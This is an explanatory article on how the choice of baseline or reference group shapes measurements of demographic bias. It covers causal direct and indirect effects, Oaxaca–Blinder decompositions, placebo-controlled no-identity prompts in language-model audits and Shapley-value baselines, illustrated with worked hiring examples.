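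The reference person's age matters as much as his race and gender. If a model steadily favours younger people, then with a reference age of 60, everyone below 60 gets a positive score for age and everyone above 60 gets a negative one, so readers would see both positive and negative discrimination. With a reference age of 20, everyone older than 20 gets a negative score, so readers would see only negative discrimination.

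### Direct and indirect effects

When a tester changes "man" to "woman" in a CV, the work history stays the same. In real life, gender can affect work history, for instance if women take more time out of work to raise children. The direct effect of gender on a decision is its effect when everything else about the applicant stays fixed. The indirect effect comes through something gender has influenced, such as work history.

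The distinction can determine whether a gap counts as discrimination. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". The court's question is about the direct effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which Berkeley rejected women more often than men because women applied to more competitive departments. Some researchers regard an effect through choice of department as fair, and have proposed a version of counterfactual fairness that covers only the causal paths judged unfair.

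Measuring the two effects separately requires a baseline, as an invented example shows. A model scores applicants from 0 to 1, using only their gender and whether their work history is full or interrupted:

| Work history | Score for a man | Score for a woman | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% | 25% |
| Interrupted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 75% |

The average scores are

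men: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725

women: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.525

so the gap is 0.20. Assume that no outside factor is linked to both gender and work history. The whole gap then comes from gender, either directly or through history.

An identity swap on a single CV has a definite result. It costs a man with a full history 0.20 and a man with an interrupted history nothing. The average direct effect depends on how common each history is, and men and women differ in that. Holding history at men's distribution,

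direct effect = 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.15.

Holding it at women's distribution,

direct effect = 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.75 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.05.

The direct effect is either three-quarters of the gap or one-quarter of it. To see where the rest goes, combine each group's work histories with each group's scores:

| | Scored as men | Scored as women |
|---|---|---|
| Men's work histories | 0.725 | 0.575 |
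| Women's work histories | 0.575 | 0.525 |

The actual averages are at the top left and the bottom right. To get from the first to the second, we can change either the scoring or the histories first. Whichever change comes first lowers the average by 0.15 and the other lowers it by another 0.05, so the first change gets the larger share of the gap. The two mixed averages are both 0.575 only because of the numbers in this example.

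Both direct effects are useful, depending on what the company wants to know. Women would gain only 0.05 from being scored as men, because most of them have interrupted histories, and the model treats men and women with such histories alike. Men would lose 0.15 from being scored as women.

A tester running an identity-swap audit can choose a baseline without noticing. Relabelling real men's CVs as women's gives an average penalty of 0.15, relabelling real women's CVs as men's gives 0.05, and using equal numbers of both gives 0.10. The test and model are the same in all three cases, but the starting CVs contain different work histories.

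Pearl's definitions include a reference value, written x*, for this reason. With men as the reference, the direct effect is −0.15, the change in men's average score if the model scored them as women. The indirect effect is also −0.15, the change in men's average score if they had women's work histories but the model still scored them as men. These effects add up to −0.30, but the total effect is −0.20.

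The extra 0.10 comes from double counting. Half of the men would move from a full to an interrupted history. The direct effect includes a 0.20 gender penalty for each of them, but that penalty no longer applies once their history is interrupted. Averaged over all men, the overcount is half of 0.20, or 0.10. With women as the reference, the sum is too small. Women would gain 0.05 from being scored as men and 0.05 from having men's histories, but this total of 0.10 leaves out the further 0.10 they would gain only if both changed.

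Pearl proves that the parts do fit together if one of them runs in the opposite direction. The total effect of going from man to woman equals the direct effect of going from man to woman minus the indirect effect of going from woman to man:

−0.20 = −0.15 − 0.05.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that in linear models the direct and indirect effects add up. In such a model, gender would have the same effect for every work history, and the choice of reference would change only the signs. The example isn't linear because the gender penalty applies only to full histories.

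Current research on language models keeps this arrangement. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the direct effect by holding variables such as work history at the values they have in one group, and the indirect effect by the reverse change. In the example, this method would give a direct effect of 0.15 and an indirect effect of 0.05 if that group were men, but a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.15 if it were women. Real data usually also need a third part, for links between gender and the outcome that gender doesn't cause. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) separates out this part before dividing the causal effect into direct and indirect effects.

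Pearl suggests using the indirect effect to predict how much preference would remain if a law stopped employers from asking about gender and they had no other clue to it. He reasons that any remaining preference would come through qualifications. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) objects that the calculation doesn't really remove the direct path, and that its result depends on the reference. The example supports this objection, since the predicted gap is 0.15 if the employer scores every applicant as a man and 0.05 if it scores every applicant as a woman. An employer who doesn't know the gender might do neither, so finding the actual gap would require the scores it gives to anonymous CVs, which aren't in the table.

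### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Labour economists call this the reference-group problem, or index number problem, of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published the method in 1973, and economists still use it to split wage gaps into a part "explained" by characteristics such as experience and an "unexplained" part. They often read the unexplained part as discrimination, though it also includes the effects of anything missing from the data.

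The method fits a separate regression for each group. In the hiring example, a full work history adds 0.3 to a man's score and 0.1 to a woman's. These are the coefficients, written β. With μ for the share of a group that has a full history, and men's coefficient as the reference,

explained part = [μ(men) − μ(women)] × β(men) = (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.3 = 0.15,

which leaves 0.05 unexplained. With women's coefficient, the explained part is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and 0.15 is unexplained.

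"Taking men as the reference" means different things in different methods. In an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, it means using men's coefficients, which gives an unexplained part of 0.05. In Pearl's definition of the direct effect, it means holding work history at men's distribution, which gives an effect of 0.15. A report should therefore state which quantity it took from which group.

Economists have proposed several ways to choose the coefficients. For equal numbers of men and women, the results in the example are as follows:

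| Coefficient used | Value | Explained by history | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Women's | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| From one pooled regression | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

Using men's coefficients assumes that without discrimination everyone would be scored as men are, so any unequal treatment counts as a penalty for women, whereas using women's coefficients counts it as a premium for men. The Maastricht exams showed that distinguishing a penalty from a premium requires evidence from outside the two groups. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found that some published studies use men as the reference, some use women, and some report both. Several report only one without giving a reason.

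With a weighted average, the explained part is 0.05 + 0.10w, where w is the weight on men's coefficient, so a researcher can get any answer between 0.05 and 0.15 by choosing w. Equal weights are one common choice, and here they give the same result as averaging the two decompositions. Another is to weight each group by its size, but then the result depends on the mix of applicants, as it does with any population average. If 80% of the applicants were men, the explained part would be 0.13 and the unexplained part 0.07.

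The pooled approach fits one regression to everybody and treats its coefficients as the ones that would hold without discrimination. But if the regression leaves out gender, it can attribute an effect of gender to work history. Suppose the model ignored work history and gave every man 0.7 and every woman 0.5. The gap would still be 0.20, all of it due to gender. Because most applicants with full histories are men, applicants with full histories would average 0.65 in the pooled data, against 0.55 for those with interrupted histories. The regression's coefficient for a full history would be 0.10, and a quarter of the gap would count as explained by work history, even though work history has no effect on anyone's score. Including gender in the pooled regression removes this error. In the original example, it gives a coefficient of 0.20, which is again an average of the two groups' coefficients.

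Quintero and colleagues add that a coefficient for "a world without discrimination" may have no counterpart outside the labour market. For example, when two hospitals have different death rates, there may be no neutral standard of care to use as the reference.

The choice of reference can even change the sign of the result. Suppose that in the hiring example women with interrupted histories scored 0.6 instead of 0.5, so that the model penalised women with full histories but favoured women with interrupted ones. Holding history at men's distribution, the direct effect would be

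0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125

in favour of men. Holding it at women's distribution, it would be

0.25 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.025,

which favours women slightly. Both results would be correct averages of the same four scores.

Quintero and colleagues looked for such reversals by comparing death rates for men and women in 139 subsets of 3,429 intensive-care patients. Changing the reference changed the sign of the explained or the unexplained part in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The more flexible model therefore made reversals more common in these data.

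Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference, the same differences should have made men's death rate 0.7 points lower than women's. The first result would lead a doctor to look for reasons why men arrive in worse condition, but the second would not.

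The evidence that reversals can occur is stronger than the evidence on how often they do. A hundred of the 139 subsets were random samples of the same patients, so they overlap heavily. Quintero and colleagues call a reversal significant if at least one of the two opposite estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Even by that standard, only two of the 27 reversals with linear regression were significant at the 5% level, compared with 19 of the 76 with TabPFN. In the heart-rate example, neither the −0.7 points nor the overall gap could be distinguished from zero. Reversals were rare in a second dataset, on income and health insurance in the United States.

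## Testing whether a prompt with no stated identity is neutral

A prompt with no stated identity is easy to write and doesn't make one group the standard for another. It can also let a researcher tell a penalty for women from a premium for men. But this comparison fails if the model assumes a gender when none is stated, or if the words that state a gender have other effects on the response, and both can happen.

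A model may assume an identity when the prompt states none. If it treats every CV with no stated gender as a man's, the no-identity score equals the man's score, and the whole difference between men's and women's scores looks like a penalty for women, whatever its real cause. If it picks an identity according to how common each group is, the baseline becomes another average of the groups, as it would have for any Maastricht graders who guessed.

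Adding any detail can also change the output. Let f(placebo) be the score of the same CV with a placebo attribute, such as a house number, in place of the gender. Then

f(woman) − f(no identity) = [f(placebo) − f(no identity)] + [f(woman) − f(placebo)].

The left-hand bracket is the effect of adding any detail, and the rest is the effect of that detail being "woman". Suppose the CV in the invented hiring example scores 0.61 with a house number instead of a gender. The woman's −0.07 then splits into −0.04 for the extra detail and −0.03 for her gender. The man's −0.03 splits into −0.04 for the extra detail and +0.01 for his gender, so his gender now appears to raise the score slightly.

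Real models can react strongly to details that shouldn't matter. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) reports that Google's Gemma 4 12B strongly preferred the cheaper of two flights, but adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered the probability that it chose that flight to about one half. That sentence states no gender, race or age, and neither does "assistant", a possible base persona for patching experiments. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours lowered models' performance by up to 30 percentage points.

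### Demographic details against house numbers

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, tested for both problems. They asked GPT-4o and Claude to rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness, on five-point scales. People had already rated the same texts, and the dataset records each rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education. The models rated every text under three kinds of prompt:

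| Prompt | What it told the model about the person it should rate as |
|---|---|
| Demographic | The gender, race, age, occupation and education of someone who had rated the text |
| Placebo | A height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys, all picked at random |
| No identity | Either nothing, or that the person was of "any gender, any race, any age" and had any occupation and education |

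Schäfer and colleagues then measured how far the demographic and placebo prompts moved each rating from its no-identity value, ignoring the direction. They don't give an overall average for the placebo prompts, but it can be calculated from their figures for food, sleep and friends, because every placebo prompt said the person enjoys one of these.

| Task and model | Average shift, demographic | Average shift, placebo | Range across placebo details |
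|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23–0.28 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.21 |

In three of the four rows, star signs and house numbers moved the ratings more than gender, race, age, job and education did. Someone who ran only the demographic prompts could have reported the whole 0.19 for GPT-4o as an effect of identity.

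Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the demographic effects are more systematic, because some demographic groups moved the ratings more than others, while the placebo effects did not differ notably between, for example, one house number and another. They suggest that the placebo shifts look large because absolute differences also count random movements up and down.

Their main example for GPT-4o is weak. On offensiveness, the average shift was 0.18 for prompts describing a man, 0.20 for a woman and 0.29 for a non-binary person. But the shifts for star signs varied almost as widely, from 0.21 for Gemini to 0.29 for Cancer, and only 124 of the 4,500 demographic prompts described a non-binary person. If each rating either stays the same or moves by one point, the 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.04, which puts it about two and a half standard errors above the average. The results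 contain about 100 such figures for groups of reasonable size, so we would expect one outlier like this by chance. The difference also didn't recur with Claude, whose shift on offensiveness was 0.17 for both men and non-binary people.

The evidence is much better for Claude's politeness ratings. The shift grew with the stated age, from 0.16 for people under 25 to 0.26 for those over 65, with more than 800 prompts in every age band. It also grew with education, from 0.17 for a high-school diploma to 0.21 for a college degree and 0.25 for a graduate degree. No placebo attribute produced a similar trend. Heights from 140 to 210 cm, for example, all gave shifts between 0.18 and 0.20. The claim that demographic effects are more systematic therefore holds for Claude's politeness ratings, but these results don't establish it for GPT-4o.

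Averaging the signed shifts would have been a better test, because random movements would cancel out. Schäfer and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, at the models' default settings, where the same prompt can get different answers. Part of each shift may be due to chance, and running the no-identity prompt twice would have shown how much.

The two no-identity wordings gave similar results. For example, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were further from Black raters' ratings than from White raters' by 0.21 points when the prompt included "any gender, any race" and by 0.22 points when it didn't mention gender or race. This is reassuring, but two sets of ratings can be equally far from a group's ratings and still differ from each other on individual texts.

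### Whose ratings a model matches when the prompt names nobody

Schäfer and colleagues looked for a default persona in two ways, with different results. When they compared the models' no-identity ratings with human ratings, both models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black raters, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. On offensiveness, the models' ratings were also closer to those of younger raters. Gender made no significant difference. These effects are small, and the raters' demographics explained less than 2% of the variation in the distance between their ratings and the models'.

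Schäfer and colleagues also checked which demographic prompt changed a model's own ratings least. If a model's default is a White rater, telling it that the rater is White should change its ratings little. No group consistently produced the smallest change. Specifying a White rater changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings less than specifying a Black rater did (0.18 against 0.22), but it changed Claude's very slightly more (0.16 against 0.15). They conclude that neither model has a single default persona.

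A model's answers can be further from Black raters' real judgements than from other raters' and still hardly change when the prompt identifies the rater as Black, because the model may represent Black raters' views inaccurately. Comparing the model's answers with human ratings shows whose views it reproduces. Comparing its answers across prompts matters more for choosing a baseline, because an identity effect is a difference between two of the model's own outputs.

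A larger follow-up, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), tested how 23 models with publicly available weights rated offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings in each human group. With no identity stated, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. In models trained to follow instructions, the average difference in fit between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale. The models again matched men and women about equally well. Most models trained to follow instructions were closest to the youngest raters, whereas models without that training were generally closest to the oldest, so the training can change which age group a model matches by default.

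Naming a group often failed to correct the mismatch. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a woman raised its average offensiveness rating by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, although women's real ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average. Every race and gender profile raised the politeness ratings, including the Asian profile, even though Asian raters scored the emails lower than average. Having any profile in the prompt might explain this, but Occhipinti and colleagues compared demographic profiles only with an empty prompt, so they can't separate that effect from the effect of what the profile states.

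### The search for a default person

Research on image models had already suggested that "person" isn't a neutral word. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) recounts two earlier findings. In 2022, Wolfe and Caliskan showed that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, tended to label white and male faces simply "person" while marking the race or gender of others. In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan found that when the image generator Stable Diffusion was prompted with "a person", its pictures most resembled light-skinned Western men.

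Balestri's own results with newer generators are less uniform. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for 400 photorealistic pictures each of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Over 96% of the people in both models' pictures were white, but Google's model produced mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men. Unlike an image generator, which has to give a person some appearance, a language model can write about an applicant without specifying a gender.

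Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, inferred language models' default identity from how much each demographic description changed a reply. Five models played a character called Blake speaking to one called Alex in 100 social scenarios, with and without these descriptions. Tan and Lee converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the reply with no description. The descriptions of Blake that changed the reply least were "abled" in all five models; "middle-aged", "native-born" and "atheist" in four; and "Caucasian", "centrist" and "average-looking" in three.

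Tan and Lee describe the default persona as male, but their evidence on gender is mixed. Describing Blake as "male" changed Blake's replies least in two models, and describing Blake as "female" changed them least in two others. For Alex, the person being spoken to, "male" changed the replies least in all four models.

A small change in the reply doesn't prove that the description matches the model's default. "Average-looking" gives a model little to write about, so adding it might barely change the reply, whatever the default is. One description also has to change the reply least, even if the differences between descriptions are tiny. A placebo description would show how much a reply changes when the added words are irrelevant.

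Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025) used numerical ratings instead in *The Biased Samaritan*. They wrote 103 everyday scenarios in which a character could help someone, each in four wordings, and asked ten models to rate how likely the character was to help, from 1 to 100. In the control condition, the character was just a "person". Only three of the ten models rated men significantly differently from the control. On average, women scored 1.8 points above the control and non-binary people 6.7 points above. White and middle-aged characters also tended to score close to the control, while all ten models rated senior citizens above it. Fagan and colleagues conclude that the models' default is a white man in early or middle adulthood, and that the models mostly favour everyone else.

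The ratings by race reveal a problem with inferring a default this way. These are the differences from "person" for four of the models:

| Model | White | African American | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.43 | +6.83 | +6.10 | +8.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.73 | +11.23 | +8.15 | +9.64 |
| GPT-4o | −3.27 | −1.38 | −1.06 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −7.62 | −5.87 | −4.52 | −1.73 |

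For Claude and Gemini, the White character is closest to the control. For the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, the Native American character is closest and the White character is furthest away. The closest group is probably not always a model's default, since it is hard to believe that these two models default to Native American when no identity is stated.

A likelier explanation is that each figure combines two effects:

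f(group) − f(person) = m + e(group),

where m is the effect of mentioning any race and e(group) is the further effect of that particular race. If GPT-4 Turbo does assume that people are White, then e(White) is zero and m is −7.62. The figure for Native Americans, −1.73, would then be −7.62 plus a bonus of 5.89, so they end up near the control only because the two effects almost cancel. It is equally possible that m is zero and GPT-4 Turbo simply rates White people as less helpful than others. These data can't tell the two apart.

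Rewording a scenario also changed the scores, with a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points, larger than most of the group effects. Fagan and colleagues used the same wordings for every group and averaged over hundreds of prompts, so much of this variation should cancel out. An auditor who phrased the control differently from the other prompts could not rely on this cancellation.

### Guessing the author of a neutral question

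Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, collected 212 questions that don't indicate who is asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They told 18 models to infer the asker's gender, race, income level and education, and whether the asker lived in a city. Grok-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models did guess, they usually chose male, White, urban and well educated.

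These rates measure how readily a model guesses when instructed to. They don't show that it makes the same assumption when it simply answers the question. Panda and colleagues tested that separately by comparing three models' ordinary answers with the answers each gave when the prompt stated that the author was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was usually closer to the answer for the gender that the model had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 mini had guessed male, for example, its ordinary answers were an average distance of 0.93 from the answers for a man and 0.96 from the answers for a woman.

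The guesses are only weakly connected to ordinary answers. The two distances are almost equal, so most of the difference between the answers must come from something other than which gender the prompt stated. It could come from stating a gender at all, or from chance variation between answers.

The guesses also depended on the topic. Models tended to attribute questions about software and finance to men and questions about caregiving to women. In the hiring example, a model might read a CV without a gender as a man's if the applicant is an engineer and as a woman's if the applicant is a nurse. Averaged over both occupations, the no-identity score could then fall between the scores for men and women even if it isn't neutral for any individual CV.

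Other recent results also count against a universal male default. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people using only answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and 29% of GPT-4o's characters were non-binary. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), models with no information about the user preferred answers tailored to women over equally suitable ones tailored to men. A White default has appeared in most of the tests described here, but the default gender varies with the model and the task. Anyone using a no-identity prompt as a baseline therefore has to test it on their own model and task.

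### The no-identity answer as a standard of quality

A no-identity prompt can be useful even if it isn't neutral. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one to check the quality of answers in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They wanted models to answer factual questions equally well whoever asks. Their method finds any identity in a question and has a language model judge whether the answer depends on that identity. If the answer doesn't, the method removes the identity before answering. For example, "As a high school student, I wonder which European countries use the euro" becomes a plain question about the euro.

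Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 18 identities, covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender. It reduced the differences in performance between identities by 66.3% on average. They measured those differences from the average over all 18 identities, so this figure doesn't depend on the no-identity prompt. They used that prompt to check whether removing identities had damaged the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

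| Test | No identity in the question | Identity stated, then processed by the method |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions (accuracy) | 0.803 | 0.805 |
| MMLU-Pro, on difficult general knowledge (accuracy) | 0.501 | 0.491 |
| AmbigQA, on ambiguous questions (completeness and correctness) | 0.257 | 0.260 |
| Do-Not-Answer, on harmful requests (safety score) | 0.939 | 0.941 |

This use is sound because the answers are scored against facts that are the same for every user, such as which countries use the euro. Even if Llama answered every anonymous user as it would a White man, 0.803 would still be an accuracy it can reach on these questions, and other users could reasonably expect the same.

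The comparison provides limited evidence because the method removes the identity from the prompt. If the removal succeeds, the scores should almost automatically match those for a prompt with no identity. The table shows that the rewriting did little harm. Zhang and colleagues call the no-identity result an upper bound, but three of the four processed scores are slightly above it, so "target" is a better description.

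The same comparison would not be sound for advice or opinions, which Zhang and colleagues exclude. Suppose people ask a model what to wear to a job interview, and it gives anonymous users advice meant for men. Removing every stated gender would give all users the same answer and reduce the measured differences to zero, but women would get worse advice than before.

The no-identity score also doesn't show why stating an identity lowers accuracy. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell when the prompt included a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen", and it varied by up to 3.8% between identities. A placebo sentence of the same form, such as "I am a tea drinker", would show how much of the fall comes from an extra sentence about the user.

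### How to test a no-identity prompt

One test compares at least two wordings that state no identity. For a CV, one wording could leave out the gender line and another could include "Gender: not stated". The test runs each wording several times on many CVs. Differences between runs of the same wording show how much the scores vary by chance, and differences between wordings show how much the phrasing matters. If two wordings differ by as much as the identity effect, there is no single no-identity score to use as a baseline.

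The next step is to add placebo attributes that match the identity statement in length, grammar and position. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to whole conversations. Each user message contains one cue to the user's identity, and the neutral version has filler in the same places, so the two conversations have the same structure.

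A placebo also has to be irrelevant to the task and the identity. Height, which Schäfer and colleagues used, is a doubtful choice for studying gender, since someone 190 cm tall is probably a man. Favourite colours can also be associated with gender. Using many different placebos is safer than relying on one.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how placebos can change the interpretation of a result. They asked five recent models to rank applicants for jobs and loans, and patients for urgent care. When four copies of the same profile differed only in names that signalled four races, the models always ranked them equal. The models also always declared a tie when the copies differed only in a placebo, such as a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't specific to race and don't show that the models are especially careful about it.

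In other rankings, where the profiles differed in quality, Vohra and Ravikiran also divided names of the same race and gender into made-up groups to see how often their analysis would find a difference where none should exist. Being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least about as large as the largest demographic effect they measured on the rankings.

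Researchers can use the placebo scores to test which group the no-identity prompt resembles. Comparing each group with the placebo is better than comparing it with the bare prompt, because the group and placebo prompts both contain an extra detail. If the model already assumes that applicants are men, "man" should have about the same effect as an irrelevant detail, while "woman" should have a different effect. Testing each occupation separately can reveal whether the model makes different assumptions about nurses and engineers. However, the model may react to any mention of gender in a way that it doesn't react to a house number, and a placebo can't control for this. Such a reaction is a likely explanation if the scores for men and women both differ from the placebo score in the same direction.

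Finally, compare the identity effects with the spread of the placebo effects. These invented figures extend the hiring example to averages over many CVs:

| Line in the CV | Average score |
|---|---|
| No line about gender | 0.65 |
| "Gender: not stated" | 0.64 |
| 19 placebo lines | 0.59 to 0.63, with an average of 0.61 |
| "Gender: man" | 0.62 |
| "Gender: woman" | 0.58 |

The two no-identity wordings almost agree. The man's score is within the placebo range, so there is no evidence that "man" affects the score more than any other detail would. The woman's score is below all 19 placebos. If "woman" were another irrelevant detail, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 20 lines, so it would come last one time in 20. A researcher who would also have reported an unusually high score has to count both ends of the ranking, which raises the chance to one in 10. Bringing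 it back to one in 20 would take 39 placebos.

These results would support a penalty for women of about 0.03, rather than the 0.07 that the bare no-identity prompt gives. They also fit a model that treats applicants as men by default, since "man" has about the same effect as a placebo. In that case, the no-identity prompt is a reference group rather than a neutral baseline, and the results show a gap between women and men but not which group the model treats unusually.

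An applicant deciding whether to mention her gender can ignore this difficulty, because leaving it out raises her score from 0.58 to 0.65 even if the model then treats her as a man.

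## Choosing the baseline for Shapley values

A prompt can leave gender out, but many models that score loans or job applications take a row of a table as input and need a value in every column. This problem comes up repeatedly when computing Shapley values, because the computation removes features in every possible combination.

The Shapley value of feature i, written φᵢ, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

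Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features without i, including the empty set. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present". The right-hand bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to S.

The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the share of orders in which i joins exactly the set S. The d features can be added one at a time in d! = 1 × 2 × … × d orders. If |S| is the number of features in S, then |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of these orders put the features in S before i and all the others after it. φᵢ is therefore the average change from adding i over all orders. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.

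Since every column needs a value, "removing" gender means replacing it. The simplest way is to pick one baseline, x′, and take the missing values from it. Write z(x, x′, S) for the hybrid input that has x's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest. Then

v(S) = f(z(x, x′, S)).

The hiring model with two features, gender and work history, shows how much Shapley values depend on x′. It gives 0.8 to a man with a full history, 0.6 to a woman with a full history, and 0.5 to anyone with an interrupted one. Suppose we want to explain the 0.5 given to a woman with an interrupted history, and the baseline is a man with a full history. Changing gender first lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6. Changing history first lowers it to 0.5, and changing gender afterwards has no effect. Gender's Shapley value is the average of −0.20 and 0, which is −0.10.

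| Baseline | Its score | Credit to gender | Credit to work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, full history | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Man, interrupted history | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, full history | 0.6 | 0 | −0.10 |

The two zeros for gender have different causes. Gender gets no credit when the baseline is a man with an interrupted history because the model scores the two applicants alike. When the baseline is a woman with a full history, gender is the same in both rows, so it gets no credit, just as a black pixel gets none against a black baseline.

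Matching the baseline to the person can be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) suggests giving a rejected loan applicant a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change. All the credit then goes to things she can change, such as whether she has a high-school diploma. But the same choice would hide discrimination, because a lender that explained every rejection against a baseline of the applicant's own gender would never report gender as a reason.

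An auditor can instead use a baseline that differs from the applicant only in gender. The Shapley calculation then attributes the whole difference in score to gender, so it gives the same result as an identity swap. For a woman with a full history, that result is −0.20.

### Zero, and the person who is half male

Software often uses zero for every feature as the baseline, which can make the explanation depend on how the features are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. They write the model in two equivalent ways, which differ only in which gender is 0 and which is 1, and explain the same man's prediction. Being male gets a credit of 0 under one coding and −10 under the other.

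In a linear model, a feature's credit is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the baseline's:

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

When the baseline is x′ᵢ = 0, one version compares the man with another man, and the other compares him with a woman. In both versions, the baseline person also has a height and weight of zero.

Using the mean of each column instead removes the dependence on coding. Swapping 0 and 1 reverses the sign of both the coefficient and the difference between the man's value and the mean, so their product stays the same. If half the people in the data are men, being male gets −5 and being female gets +5 under either coding.

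Using the mean as the baseline creates a baseline person who is partly male. A linear model gives this person the average of everybody's predictions, so the mean does little harm, but other models may not. If 60% of the sample are men, a decision tree that splits the gender column at 0.5 will treat the average person as a man, which makes men the reference group. The problem is worse with race. If a programmer has numbered five racial categories from 1 to 5, a mean of 2.6 has no meaning, and numbering them in another order would change it.

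### Background samples

Averaging the model's outputs avoids the half-male person. The researcher takes a background sample of n real people, fills the missing features with each person's values in turn, and averages the results:

v(S) = (1/n) Σ f(z(x, b, S)), where b runs over the people in the sample.

Researchers call the results marginal Shapley values. They equal the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over the sample, so the hiring figures can be calculated from the table above. Suppose half the applicants are men. Then 37.5% of all applicants are men with full histories. The woman's gender has a nonzero Shapley value only when the baseline is one of these men, and that value is −0.10, so the marginal Shapley value of her gender is 0.375 × (−0.10) = −0.0375.

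| Background sample | Average score | Credit to gender | Credit to work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.625 | −0.0375 | −0.0875 |
| Men only | 0.725 | −0.075 | −0.15 |
| Women only | 0.525 | 0 | −0.025 |

The first row explains why the woman scored 0.5 rather than 0.625, a score that no applicant in the example has. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general point that there may be no real case with the average output that the explanation uses for comparison.

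The mix of people in the sample can also make a plainly sexist model look mild. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a removals company where 90% of the applicants are men. Half of all applicants are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. One model recommends every man and no women. A second recommends only men who are good lifters. Both give a man who lifts well a score of 1, and these are the credits for his score:

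| How the missing features are filled | First model: male | First model: good lifter | Second model: male | Second model: good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| From every combination equally often | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With all applicants as the background, being male gets a credit of only 0.10 in a model that uses nothing but gender, because the average score is already 0.9, which leaves only 0.10 to explain. A woman rejected by the same model would get −0.90 for her gender. In the second model, an applicant needs both features equally, but lifting gets nine times as much credit because fewer applicants have it. An auditor who looked only at the explanations for successful men would conclude that gender hardly mattered.

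Giving every combination equal weight fixes this example, but it can fill the background with very unusual people. Merrick and Taly tried it on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Values drawn evenly from the whole range almost always included some capital gains, though over 90% of the people in the data had none. As a result, the method attributed nearly all of one person's low score, −0.79, to having no capital gains.

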